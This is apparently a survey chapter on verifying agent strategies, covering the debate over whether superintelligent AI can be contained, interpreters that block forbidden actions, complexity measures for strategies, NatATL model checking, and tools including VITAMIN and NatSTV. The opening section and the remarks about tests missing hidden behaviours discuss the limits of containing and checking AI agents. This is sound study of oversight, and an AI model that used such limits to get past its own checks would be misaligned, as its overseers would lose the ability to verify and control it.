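Alfonseca and colleagues reject restricted classes of programs because they think a superintelligent system would need an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input. They argue that problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change are too complex for the restrictions that formal verification imposes. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably.

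*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that a capable system would choose programs that are likely to finish and to help with its problems, rather than run arbitrary ones. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but this hardly makes people "unpredictable in principle". The response makes a good case that the hardest programs may be rare in practice, but it does not provide a guarantee, since a system can have good reasons for choosing a program that turns out to be harmful.

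A system can be able to carry out any computation and still have a provable safety property, contrary to what Gumbau Mezquita's argument assumes. An example is an interpreter that executes any program it receives but skips every command to delete data. If all commands have to pass through the interpreter, a short proof shows that it never deletes anything. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this proof, because the interpreter is a single program and the proof doesn't depend on what the programs inside it do.

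This works only if the interpreter can recognise the forbidden action when it occurs, which is easy for "delete this file" but not for "cause harm eventually". If the agent sends a program to another computer without this protection, the interpreter has to determine what the program will do there, and the puzzle construction applies again. The interpreter could allow only programs from a list that it can check, but this would also block some safe and possibly useful actions. The interpreter also cannot ensure that the agent finishes its task. A time limit would ensure that every request gets an answer, but the answer may be that the agent stopped before finishing.

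How much generality a developer has to give up depends more on the agent's actions than on its computations. For a server migration, a short list of permitted commands may be enough. For an agent that has to write and release new software for other people's computers, nobody can specify every useful program in advance. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, grants that worst-case theorems don't make every restricted system hard to verify, but considers them the right standard for anyone who promises safety under open-ended conditions. That standard is reasonable if the promise covers any program the agent may write. A developer may still be able to prove a narrower promise that covers only a known set of commands and a stated model of the environment.

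## What it means to bound the complexity of a strategy

A developer can insist on a simple strategy instead of accepting any program. But a strategy can be simple in one respect and enormous in another, so the developer has to choose a measure. Four measures are in common use, and the table applies them to the strategy of backing up first, which wins the server game with at most one fault.

| Measure | What it counts | Server strategy |
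|---|---|---|
| Memory states | the different things the agent may have to remember about the past | 1 |
| Rule length | the total size of the conditions in an ordered list of "if condition, then action" rules | 3 |
| Computing time | the steps it takes to choose the next action | at most two comparisons |
| Program length | the bits in the shortest program that computes the strategy | a few hundred in an ordinary programming language |

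A limit on the strategy is different from a limit on the horizon, which restricts how long the game lasts, or on the verifier, which restricts the time or memory available for checking. A short strategy can be hard to check. Nobody knows how to check the Goldbach program, which is only a few lines long, but a computer can check a much larger controller with a thousand memory states, even in a game with a million states. A strategy that makes each decision quickly can also be hard to check. The agent that deletes the data once a program M has stopped needs only polynomial time for each decision, but no algorithm can check it for every M.

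### Counting memory states

Game theorists began counting memory states in the 1980s, after Robert Aumann suggested modelling players as finite automata. Their standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In any single round, a player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two players who always defect get less than two who always cooperate.

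*Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) represents each player's strategy as a Moore machine, which has a finite set of states, a starting state, an action for each state, and a rule that determines the next state from the current one and the opponent's latest move. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs two states, one to cooperate and one to defect. A strategy that punishes each defection with three rounds of defection needs four, one to cooperate and three to count the rounds of punishment.

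Vester (2013), in *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies*, counts memory states slightly differently. Vester's controllers choose an action based on both the memory state and the current state of the game, so a memoryless strategy has a single memory state. If the game's state recorded the opponent's latest move, tit-for-tat would also need only one. The number of memory states therefore means little unless we also know what the agent can observe about the game.

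Two histories can share a memory state exactly when a strategy continues in the same way after both. The smallest Moore machine that plays the strategy therefore has one state for each different way the strategy may continue, as Neyman explains in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. Ehud Kalai and William Stanford proved a version of this in 1988. According to *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010), they also showed that finite automata can approximate every subgame-perfect equilibrium of a repeated game.

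Suppose a user reads out an n-bit code one bit at a time, then signals the agent to repeat it. A program for this takes a few lines and n bits of storage. But the agent has to respond differently to each of the 2^n possible codes, so it needs at least 2^n memory states, which is more than a billion for a 30-bit code.

The game can still be small. At the start, the environment can secretly pick one position in the code, store only the bit at that position, and later check only the agent's answer for it. With a 30-bit code, this game has fewer than 10,000 states. The agent doesn't know which position the environment picked, so it has to remember the whole code.

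An agent with n bits of memory has 2^n possible memory states, so one that can keep a kilobyte of notes has 2^8192. A checker that searches pairs of memory state and game state can handle such an agent only if few of its memory states occur, or if many of them lead to the same behaviour.

### Limited memory in repeated games

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, players with unlimited memory always defect. Defecting is better in the last round, so cooperation in the round before cannot earn a reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Limited memory can change this outcome. To cooperate until the last of T rounds and defect only in that round, a player has to count the rounds, which takes T states. If a player with fewer states faces an opponent who always cooperates, its state in round T must be one it has already visited, so it would have defected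 earlier too.

Neyman proved in 1985 that limiting the number of states can make cooperation stable. For every k, if the game's length T is large enough and both players' machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium whose payoffs are within 1/k of those for constant cooperation. Players with more than T states can still cooperate if the agreed way of playing takes up the memory they would need for counting. But Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis showed that if both machines may have 2^(T−1) states, the only equilibrium is to defect in every round, as the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports. So whether a limit of a million states matters depends on the length of the game. A player needs far fewer states than that to exploit the end of a ten-round game, but would need more to count to the end of a game with a billion rounds.

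Rubinstein studied what happens if players also prefer a smaller machine whenever it earns the same payoff. Two tit-for-tat machines cooperate forever and never enter the "defect" state, so each player can remove that state without lowering their payoff. The remaining machine always cooperates, so an opponent can exploit it. Rubinstein proved that permanent cooperation cannot be a stable outcome if players may replace their machines at any point in the game.

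Cooperation can survive if players choose their machines only once, at the start. Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, charge players a fixed cost per state and calculate how high that cost can be. With the payoffs above, their formula gives a limit of half a point per state. A two-state machine reaches this limit by defecting in the first round, cooperating after that, and returning to its first state after any unexpected move. When two such machines play each other, each uses both of its states, so neither player can drop one without changing the play. A player who switches to constant defection saves half a point by using one fewer state but earns an average of 2.5 per round instead of 3.

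Punishment states, like fault handling in a controller, may be essential even if nothing ever triggers them. A developer who shrinks an agent's controller by deleting every state that never occurred in testing may remove its only correct response to a fault.

One can also limit the environment's memory, but an agent needs a great deal of memory to benefit from this. In the game of odds and evens, one player wins if two simultaneous choices match and the other wins if they differ. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) shows that an automaton needs about 2^n states to beat every n-state opponent. It also cites Elchanan Ben-Porath's earlier result that a player with any subexponential number of states has barely any advantage over one with n states.

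### Best replies to a known machine

Once one player's machine is fixed, the other player's choices form a graph with a node for each state of the machine and an edge for each possible action, labelled with the payoff. In an infinite game with average payoffs, a finite series of opening moves doesn't affect the average, so a best reply goes to the reachable loop with the highest average and repeats it forever. The path and the loop together need to visit each node at most once. A best reply therefore never needs more states than the machine it is played against, as Muhammad and Joseph explain, following a 1988 proof by Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein.

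This calculation can also check an agent. If the fixed machine is the agent's controller and the environment receives a payoff for causing harm, the environment's best reply leads to the worst outcome possible with that controller.

*The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games* (Gilboa, 1988) showed that finding a best reply takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed but is hard otherwise. Each opponent has its own machine, so the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of opponents. *On players with a bounded number of states* (Papadimitriou, 1992) found that the problem also becomes harder when the reply itself is limited to a few states. The loop with the highest average payoff may need more states than the limit allows, so the player has to search for the best reply that fits. A tight limit can therefore make a strategy easier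 to check but a good one harder to find.

These results assume that the player can read the opponent's machine. Fortnow and Whang's *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* describes a machine with n states that defects until the player has played a secret sequence of n − 1 moves. It then cooperates for as long as the player defects, earning the player a high payoff. A player who can read the machine finds the sequence immediately, but a player who can only play against it may need about 2^(n−1) rounds, or about a billion if n = 31. Tests of an agent can miss a hidden behaviour for the same reason, even if the agent has very few memory states.

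Best replies also become harder to compute if the limit is on computing time instead of memory states. In *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Chen, Tang and Wang (2017) consider a strategy that treats the opponent's first n moves as truth values for the n variables of a formula, then cooperates only if these values make the formula true. The strategy is quick to run, but a best reply has to solve SAT. Finding a best reply to polynomial-time strategies in games with a limited number of rounds is NP-complete. If the strategy is a circuit that updates a fixed number of stored bits, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

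The result is more extreme when the number of rounds is unlimited. Fortnow and Whang construct a polynomial-time strategy for the prisoner's dilemma that has a best reply, but no program can compute a reply whose average payoff is within 0.9 points of the best.

### The length of a rule list

Wojciech Jamroga, Vadim Malvone and Aniello Murano introduced natural strategies to model rules that a person could learn and follow. A natural strategy is an ordered list of conditions with an action for each. The agent goes through the list from the top and takes the action of the first condition that is true. The last condition is always true (⊤), so the agent always has an action to take.

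The server strategy needs three rules:

1. If copied, switch over.
2. If backed up, copy.
3. Otherwise (⊤), back up.

The agent has to move in only one other state, "start", so the third rule applies only there. If the third rule came first, the agent would never get to the other two.

The complexity of a natural strategy is the total number of symbols in its conditions. Each condition above is a single symbol, so the strategy has size 3. Aruta, Malvone and Murano (2024), in *A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability*, give a larger example for the user of a coffee machine. Its first rule tells the user to select a drink if

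¬coffee ∧ ¬selected ∧ ¬paid ∧ ¬error.

This condition has four propositions, four negations and three "and" signs, for a total of 11. The two other rules, "if selected, pay" and "otherwise, do nothing", bring the size to 13.

The logic NatATL adds such a limit to ATL. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩^(≤k) φ means that coalition A has natural strategies with a combined size of at most k that guarantee φ. In the server game with at most one fault,

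⟨⟨agent⟩⟩^(≤3) F done

is true at "start". With a limit of 2 it is false, because the agent needs three different actions, and each requires its own rule with at least one symbol.

These numbers depend on the choice of propositions. If the propositions were the three binary digits of a state number, a condition such as x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃ would have size 6. The measure also ignores how complicated the actions are. "Always run the migration script" has size 1, whatever the script does. Limiting rule length therefore doesn't guarantee that people can understand a strategy unless they also understand each proposition and action.

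A natural strategy with recall uses regular expressions, patterns that the whole history has to match. In the game with corrupted copies, one rule could be "if the history ends with 'passed' followed by 'copied', switch over". Such rules can be much more compact than a table of memory states. For example, an agent can repeat an n-bit code with one rule per position: if it is time to give that answer and the bit in that position was 1, answer 1. The final rule is to answer 0 in all other cases. Each pattern's length is roughly proportional to n, so a few thousand symbols are enough for 30 bits, while a table would need more than a billion memory states.

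Finding a suitable list is a separate problem, which *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) identifies as the practical bottleneck in NatATL model checking.

### Computing time for a family of games

Any fixed limit on a strategy's size is somewhat arbitrary. In *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, Dima and Jamroga (2023) ask why a recipe with 10 symbols should be simple enough when one with 11 is not. They consider a family of games of increasing size, all with the same objective, and ask how quickly the computing time has to grow as the games get larger. A general strategy is a program that takes the description of a game and the history so far, and always halts and outputs an action. The agents have polynomial-time ability if some general strategy wins every game in the family and takes polynomial time for each decision.

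The main example is a coffee machine that makes n cups at once. Alice and Bob make n choices between its two buttons, "request sugar" and "skip". Alice makes the first half, rounded up, and Bob makes the rest. The machine counts the requests, m, and computes F(m), the m-th number in the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ..., where each number is the sum of the two before it. It writes F(m) in binary, and each digit determines whether one of the cups gets sugar. Bob has the last cup, which gets sugar if F(m) is odd.

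Bob can always get sugar. He skips until his final choice, when the count is i, and computes F(i). If F(i) is odd, he skips again. If F(i) is even, he requests sugar, and F(i + 1) is odd because two neighbouring Fibonacci numbers are never both even. For example, if Alice has made three requests, F(3) = 2 is even, so Bob makes a fourth request and F(4) = 3 is odd.

The obvious program for F(i) calls itself to compute F(i − 1) and F(i − 2), which repeats the same work many times. It is only two or three lines long, but its running time grows like 1.618^i, so i = 100 takes on the order of 10^20 steps. If the program stores its intermediate results, the number of steps grows in proportion to i, and an even faster method takes steps proportional to log i. Bob therefore has polynomial-time ability, although the obvious program takes exponential time.

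Bob doesn't need to compute Fibonacci numbers. F(i) is even exactly when i is a multiple of three, so he only has to track the count modulo three, which takes three memory states. The slow program and the three-state controller always choose the same actions, so a long running time may be a property of one program and not of the strategy. To prove that a strategy needs a lot of time, we have to rule out every faster program.

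### A family that needs more than polynomial time

Dima and Jamroga do this with a family of games based on SAT, assuming that P differs from NP. Each game belongs to a formula that consists of clauses, such as

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₃).

A refuter secretly picks a clause. A verifier, who plays the agent's part, then goes through the variables in order and declares each one true or false. The verifier wins as soon as a declaration makes the chosen clause true, and loses if none does. Since the verifier doesn't know which clause was chosen, it can guarantee a win only if its declarations make every clause true. It can do this exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. In the example, it can declare all three variables true.

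The family contains only the games for satisfiable formulas, so the verifier can win each one. A general strategy can try all assignments until it finds one that works, which takes exponential time. Suppose there were also a polynomial-time general strategy. We could then solve SAT in polynomial time:

1. Turn the given formula into a game, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.
2. Let the strategy play once against each clause the refuter might pick.
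3. Answer "satisfiable" if it wins every time, and "unsatisfiable" otherwise.

The strategy wins every time if the formula is satisfiable, by assumption, and no strategy can win every time if it is unsatisfiable. So if P differs from NP, exponential-time ability is strictly greater than polynomial-time ability, even for a single agent with a reachability objective. In that case, the program that tries all assignments is short but, unlike the slow program for Fibonacci numbers, cannot be replaced by a polynomial-time program that wins all the same games.

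### One strategy for all sizes or one for each

The verifier's hard task is finding the assignment. For any one satisfiable formula, a small program can store a correct assignment and read it out quickly. Dima and Jamroga say that agents have adaptive ability if they can win each game with a possibly different strategy, as long as the running times of all these strategies stay within a common limit. Agents have uniform ability if they can win every game with one general strategy within that limit. In the SAT family, the verifier has adaptive polynomial-time ability but lacks uniform polynomial-time ability if P differs from NP.

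The distinction comes from computer security. A system may be safe from every attack program that works for all key lengths, yet an attacker with enough time to prepare may have a fast attack for the key length in use. To exclude such attacks, a developer has to rule out adaptive ability. A developer whose agent has to work in many installations needs uniform ability instead, or has to repeat the preparation for each one. A proof that every installation has a fast winning strategy doesn't provide one program that works in all of them.

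Neither definition requires the agent to know that its strategy wins. Dima and Jamroga require only that a winning strategy within the time limit exists, and proving that a particular program is such a strategy may take far more computation than running it.

### Why a limit on computing time leaves the problem undecidable

No algorithm can decide for every family of games whether an agent has uniform ability within a given time limit. Dima and Jamroga prove this by building a family of games from a Turing machine M. The k-th game follows the first k steps of M, and the agent loses if M halts within those steps. The agent's only action is to do nothing, so its only strategy takes constant time and wins every game exactly when M never halts. The difficulty comes entirely from the infinite family, so even the strictest limit on the strategy does not make the problem decidable.

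A second proof needs only one game, taken from the earlier construction in which a team of two agents with different information has to avoid an error forever, and can do so exactly when a Turing machine never halts. Dima and Jamroga show that if the team can win, it can win with a polynomial-time strategy, because after t moves each agent only has to simulate about t steps of the Turing machine to choose its next action. The existence problem therefore remains undecidable when the team may use only polynomial-time strategies.

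The problem is decidable for one agent in one fixed game, under any time limit that allows at least linear time. If the agent has a winning strategy, it has one that runs in linear time. That strategy may need an enormous table, but the table doesn't grow as play continues, and a limit on growth ignores constants. "Linear time" can therefore include strategies that no real computer could store.

### The shortest program

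The Kolmogorov complexity of a strategy is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Repeating back n bits has very low complexity, since the program only needs a loop and the number n. The strategy "defect if the opponent has defected more often than it has cooperated" also has very low complexity, although no finite automaton can carry it out in an infinite game, because the difference between the two counts can grow without limit.

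The choice of programming language changes the result by at most a constant, but for a strategy as small as the one for the server game, this constant can be larger than the program itself. More seriously, no algorithm can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every strategy. Writing a short program proves an upper limit, but in general it is impossible to prove that no shorter one exists.

*Game Derandomization* (Epstein, 2024) relates this measure to a randomised player's chance of winning. If a randomised player beats a fixed, deterministic environment with probability p, then some deterministic player also beats it, with a program only about log₂(1/p) bits longer than the randomised player's. The bound also includes correction terms, which are small except in very unusual environments. In Epstein's example, a blindfolded hero wanders through a labyrinth while a minotaur renumbers the doors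 in response to the hero's past choices. If random choices lead to the exit with probability 1/1024, a deterministic program about ten bits longer can find it.

To see why, suppose we write down 5,000 sequences of random choices in advance. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − 1/1024)^5000, which is less than one percent. So at least one almost certainly works, and 13 bits are enough to identify it.

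The hero's program is only guaranteed to beat one particular minotaur, but a winning strategy has to work against everything the environment may do. For verification, the result is more useful with the roles reversed, so that the environment is trying to beat a fixed agent. If random faults make a deterministic agent fail with probability 1/1000, there is usually a sequence of faults with a short description that makes it fail. Epstein's result guarantees only that such a sequence exists, and finding it may take many tests.

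### A winning strategy that no program can follow

A strategy can also be too complex for all four measures. In 1957, Michael Rabin described a game in which a player has a winning strategy that no program can carry out. *Undecidable problems* (2012) gives a short proof.

The game uses a set S of natural numbers that Emil Post constructed in 1944. A program can list all the members of S. Infinitely many numbers lie outside S, but no program can list an infinite collection of numbers that all lie outside S.

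Let g(0), g(1), g(2) and so on be the members of S in the order in which the program lists them. The game has three moves:

1. Player A picks a number x₁.
2. Player B picks a number x₂.
3. Player A picks a number x₃, and wins if x₁ + x₂ = g(x₃).

Player A can win on the last move exactly when x₁ + x₂ is in S, so Player B has to make the sum a number outside S. Player B can always do this because infinitely many numbers lie outside S, and at least one of them is larger than x₁.

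Suppose a program could compute a winning reply w(x₁) for every x₁. We could run it for x₁ = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and list the sums x₁ + w(x₁). These sums would all lie outside S, and there would be infinitely many different ones because each sum is at least as large as x₁. But no program can produce such a list, so no program can compute player B's winning replies.

The game lasts only three moves, both players see everything, and a computer can easily determine who has won. A short horizon therefore does not limit the complexity of a winning strategy when a player can choose among infinitely many moves. If player A's first number may not exceed some limit N, while the third move stays unrestricted, player B needs only a finite table of replies, which a program can store. A correct table exists for every N, but no single program can produce a correct table for every N it is given. This is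 the most extreme form of the difference between adaptive and uniform ability.

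## Does limiting the strategy make verification feasible?

Limiting the strategy can make the existence problem easier or harder. For a team whose members remember the past and see different things, the problem is undecidable. A size limit makes it decidable, because only finitely many rule lists or controllers fit under the limit and a checker can test each one. For an agent that sees everything, backward induction finds a winning strategy quickly. A size limit makes this case harder, because the solver has to find a short winning strategy, not just any winning strategy.

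### Finding a short rule list

Jamroga, Malvone and Murano (2019), in *Natural Strategic Ability*, studied how hard it is to check NatATL formulas, which state that a coalition can win with rule lists of total size at most k. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* summarises the bounds for explicit games:

| Conditions in the rule list | k fixed | k part of the input |
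|---|---|---|
| about the current state (memoryless) | in P | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| about the whole history (recall) | in Δ₂ᴾ | in PSPACE |

"Fixed" means that k stays constant, say at 5, while the game grows. The entries for recall are upper limits, so the true complexity may be lower.

Memoryless ATL without a size limit is P-complete when the agents see the whole state. Making a limit part of the input raises the complexity, because backward induction no longer works. Jamroga and colleagues illustrate this with a robber who enters a bank while the bank sets the code of its safe to 0 or 1. The game has a separate state for each code, but the same proposition, "inside", describes both. The rule "always try 0" wins from one state, and "always try 1" wins from the other. Combining these rules by backward induction would imply that the robber can win from the start. But no rule list of any size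 wins from the start, because no condition distinguishes the two states.

In *Natural Strategic Ability under Imperfect Information* (2019), the same three researchers show that almost all their complexity results carry over to agents that can't see the whole state. A rule list already gives the same action in states that satisfy the same propositions, so hiding part of the state changes little.

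Even checking a short list with recall can be hard. Suppose the environment spells out a string letter by letter, and the agent then opens a gate exactly when the history matches a regular expression r. If the agent has to open the gate every time, the list is a winning strategy exactly when r matches every string. Deciding whether an arbitrary regular expression matches every string is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

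The limit helps much more when the game has a compact description. For such games, memoryless ATL with hidden information is P^NEXP-complete because a strategy table may need exponentially many entries. A rule list of size k takes little memory however many states the game has, so a solver can try every list in polynomial space, which lowers the complexity to PSPACE. This is a large drop in theory, but the solver may still take exponential time.

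### Limiting memory states

Limiting a controller to k memory states has a similar effect. Vester showed that under this limit, ATL with hidden information is Δ₂ᴾ-complete and ATL* is PSPACE-complete, as they are for memoryless strategies. An algorithm can guess a controller for each team member and check the combined system. With three agents and ten memory states each, this system has at most 1,000 times as many states as the game.

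The result assumes that the number of agents is fixed and that the limit k adds k symbols to the input. A limit of a million therefore adds a million symbols rather than seven. If k were written in digits, the controllers could be exponentially larger than the problem's description.

If the controllers must be finite but may have any size, the problem is undecidable again for three or more players. In Vester's construction, an opponent sends a signal to each of two team members. A member who receives the signal after v rounds must give the v-th configuration of a Turing machine (its tape contents, head position and internal state). The opponent can expose mistakes by choosing when to signal each member. If both get the signal in the same round, their answers must match, and if they get it one round apart, one answer must follow from the other by a single step of the machine.

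A controller with k memory states can output at most k different configurations. The team therefore has a winning pair of finite controllers exactly when the machine eventually repeats a configuration, and no algorithm can decide whether it does. If the machine never repeats one, the team can win, but only with unlimited memory.

### Adding random events

Limiting memory also makes verification decidable for a single agent in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024) report in *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* that, with a fixed memory limit, deciding whether the agent can reach its goal with a given probability is NP-complete for strategies that don't randomise. For strategies that do randomise, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers,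 a problem that lies between NP and PSPACE.

Berthon and colleagues extend NatATL to games with random events. They classify the problem as Δ₂ᴾ-complete for rule lists that don't randomise and place it in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, for lists that do. Their proof for lists that don't randomise uses an algorithm that guesses a list and checks it in polynomial time. This works for memoryless lists, because once the agent's actions are fixed, only the opponents have choices left to make. For lists with recall, the gate example shows that checking can be PSPACE-hard, so the classification needs a further argument in that case.

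### What "polynomial for fixed k" hides

For fixed k, a solver can try every rule list, and the number of lists is polynomial in the numbers of propositions and actions. The published bound on the number of memoryless lists is of the order

(|Prop| + |Bool|)^(k²) · |Act|^k,

where |Prop| is the number of propositions, |Bool| the number of logical connectives and |Act| the number of actions. The k² comes from allowing k conditions with k symbols each. With four propositions, two connectives and three actions, the formula gives about 2.7 × 10^8 lists for k = 3 and 2.3 × 10^14 for k = 4.

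These numbers overstate the work, because k limits the *total* size of the conditions. A list of size 3 can't contain three conditions with three symbols each. Counting the lists directly, with "not" and "and" as the connectives and ⊤ as the final condition, gives much smaller numbers:

| Limit k | Published bound | Rule lists of size at most k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,664 | 39 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^8 | 507 |
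| 4 | 2.3 × 10^14 | 6,735 |
| 10 | 3.9 × 10^82 | 3.8 × 10^10 |

The direct count still grows exponentially, by a factor of about 13 for each additional symbol. A computer that checks a thousand lists per second would need more than a year for k = 10. The count is much higher with a larger vocabulary. With 20 propositions and five actions, there are at least 5 × 10^18 lists of size 10, even if every condition is a single symbol. The running time is polynomial for fixed k, but k is in the exponent, so a solver with a realistic vocabulary can check every list only when k is small.

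### Two tools that search for rule lists

VITAMIN is an open-source model checker for multi-agent systems. Aruta and colleagues added a NatATL module that tries rule lists from smallest to largest. For each list, it deletes every move that the list rules out, then checks whether every remaining path meets the objective. The first list that passes is therefore a smallest winning one.

In tests by Aruta and colleagues, the response time stayed steady even for models with millions of states, but it rose with the size limit k and the number of agents. They recommend a limit of at most 10 for one agent and less for several. If no list works, the module has to generate all of them before it can answer "no". It therefore runs an ordinary ATL check first, which ignores the size limit, and skips the search if no strategy of any size exists. In the server game with unlimited faults, the check finds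 no strategy, so no search is needed. With one fault and a limit of 2, the check finds that a strategy exists, and the module still has to try all the lists before concluding that none is short enough.

For rules with recall, the module unrolls the game into a tree. Aruta and colleagues limited this tree to a height of 5 in their tests to keep the tool fast. The server game can take six moves, so a tree of this height would be too short to show that the agent always finishes.

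NatSTV, a tool from the Polish Academy of Sciences, also handles agents with hidden information. It searches depth-first for an ordinary memoryless strategy, writes it as a rule list, and then removes redundant conditions (*NatSTV*, 2025). The tool is sound, so any list it finds wins, but it is not complete, so it can miss winning lists that exist, including shorter ones.

One of its test cases is an election in which a coercer tries to learn how people voted and may punish them. With four voters, NatSTV found a strategy that lets the coercer punish a disobedient voter, and simplified it from 18,043 symbols to 1,831. A voter who wants to vote for a certain candidate without the coercer finding out needs a strategy of only three symbols, however many other voters there are. The voter votes for that candidate if they haven't already, and otherwise does nothing.

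Restricting the search to short strategies did not make the game smaller. Building the model took six seconds for four voters and more than four minutes for five. For six, it exceeded the two-hour limit, so the search for a rule list never began.

### What a failed search establishes

One winning rule list proves that the agent can achieve its objective. NatATL limits only the coalition's strategies, so a winning list has to work against everything the environment may do, however complicated. The result still holds if the limit is raised.

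A search that finds no successful list up to size k doesn't rule out a larger one. Jamroga and colleagues describe a ticket machine for which a customer could follow a list of size 13. Rearranging the rules gives a successful list of size 5, and no smaller list works. A complete search limited to size 4 would correctly find no strategy, even though the customer can buy a ticket by following the list of size 5.

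Such games exist for every limit. In one of Vester's examples, an agent without a clock has to wait exactly k rounds and then act. It can win with k memory states but not with k − 1.

The effect of a limit therefore depends on whether the claim is that someone can or cannot do something. Limiting the agent to a list of size 10 strengthens the claim that it can finish the migration, but weakens the claim that it cannot delete the data. Safety claims are often about what an agent cannot do, and a tighter limit makes them easier to prove by excluding more of the behaviour that the proof should cover.

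The choice of propositions can cause the same error. The robber has no winning rule list of any size, but a robber who could see the safe's code could win by entering it. A proof that no rule list works applies to an agent only if the rules' conditions can describe what it observes and remembers.

### Where a limit can come from

Jamroga and colleagues developed their measure for people. They cite experiments in which people's difficulty in learning a concept was often proportional to the length of the shortest logical formula for it. They suggest that a limit of 50 might be enough to rule out vote buying, because most voters would neither follow nor trust a more complicated scheme. This argument doesn't apply to software, which can follow a list of a million rules as reliably as a list of ten.

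The right limit is uncertain even for people. Aruta and colleagues stopped at 10 because they considered it hard for a person to keep track of more than ten rules. But *NatSTV* (Kamiński, Kurpiewski and Jamroga, 2025), a set of slides about the tool, gives a list of size 17 with 11 rules for a voter in vVote, which the Australian state of Victoria used in 2014. If this is the shortest list that works, a limit of 10 would imply that voters can't use the system.

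A developer can also enforce a limit by taking the agent's actions only from an interpreter that rejects rule lists with more than k symbols. A complete search up to k then covers every strategy the agent can run. The actions themselves must also be simple, because the limit doesn't apply to them.

Beyond a certain size, longer memoryless lists add no new behaviours. Four propositions have 16 combinations of truth values, so with three actions there are at most 3^16 = 43,046,721 behaviours. A list of at most 134 symbols can describe any of them, with one condition for each combination except the last. Searching these behaviours would cover every k at once and involve far fewer cases than searching the 38 billion lists of size at most 10, many of which behave identically. But this works only for a small vocabulary, because 20 propositions have more than a million combinations.

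A single agent with recall can base its decisions on its belief set, so in a game with n states it needs at most 2^n − 1 memory states to reach a goal or avoid a forbidden event. For a team whose members see different things, no algorithm can compute such a limit for every game. If one could, trying every controller up to that size would decide Vester's problem, which is undecidable.

A solver can sometimes prove a "cannot" claim without choosing a limit. It gives the agent extra power, for instance by letting it see the whole state, and checks whether it can win. If even this stronger agent can't, no rule list works either. Kurpiewski (2025), in *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams*, develops more refined approximations for memoryless strategies with hidden information, which give a lower and an upper bound on what the agents can achieve. If the lower bound is "yes" or the upper bound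 is "no", the question is settled; otherwise it remains open. Kurpiewski reports conclusive results for some models with millions of states, which exact methods could not handle.

### Letting a language model propose the rules

The most recent attempt to avoid the long search uses a language model to guess a good rule list. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, from June 2026, tests this with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model receives the game, the coalition, the objective and the limit k, and proposes a memoryless rule list. A program rejects proposals in the wrong format, then VITAMIN checks whether the list respects the limit and wins. If the list fails this check but an ordinary ATL check shows that some strategy exists, the model receives an explanation of the failure and one more attempt.

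The researchers built a dataset of 4,211 games with objectives. Five experts wrote the original examples, and a program produced variants by renaming actions, changing the limit, redirecting moves or adding an agent that interferes. The researchers kept all variants of an example in the same part of the data so that the language model could not be tested on a renamed copy of a game used to develop its prompt.

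On 1,411 test cases, the system was right in 1,298, or 92 percent. The errors consisted of 41 "false positives" and 72 "false negatives", but these labels don't have their usual meaning:

| Label | What happened |
|---|---|
| true positive | VITAMIN accepted the proposed list |
| false positive | VITAMIN rejected the proposed list |
| true negative | the language model proposed no list, and no strategy of any size exists |
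| false negative | the language model proposed no list, but some strategy exists, possibly a larger one |

The 41 "false positives" are lists that the checker rejected, not losing strategies that it accepted. If the checker is sound, every list it accepts wins.

Some of the "false negatives" may be correct answers, because the ATL check behind this label ignores the limit. For example, in the server game with one fault and a limit of 2, a language model that correctly proposed no strategy would receive a "false negative". The dataset includes such cases because the experts wanted the limit to make some coalitions fail.

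The 92 percent accuracy excludes 51 cases in which the system ran out of output length. Counting these as failures would lower the accuracy to about 89 percent. The correct answers also include true negatives, which the ATL check can identify without a language model, so only the accepted lists are evidence that the language model can find strategies.

The paper also compares running times with those of NatSTV:

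| System | States | Agents in the coalition | Limit k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 s |
| NatSTV | 10 | 3 | 8 | 95.7 s |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 312.5 s |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | timeout |
| language model with VITAMIN | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 s |
| language model with VITAMIN | 10 | 2 | 5 | 80 s |
| language model with VITAMIN | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 s |
| language model with VITAMIN | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 s |

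The paper presents this as an advantage over exhaustive verification, but NatSTV's developers say their tool is not exhaustive. The exhaustive tool is VITAMIN's earlier module, which tries every list but is missing from the table.

The large limit in the last row is also less impressive than it looks. Raising k from 10 to 100 makes the task vastly larger for a tool that has to rule out every list, but easier for a system that needs only one winning list, because the shorter lists are still allowed and many longer ones now count too. Aruta and colleagues found that winning lists were usually small, so even the exhaustive module tends to finish early when a solution exists.

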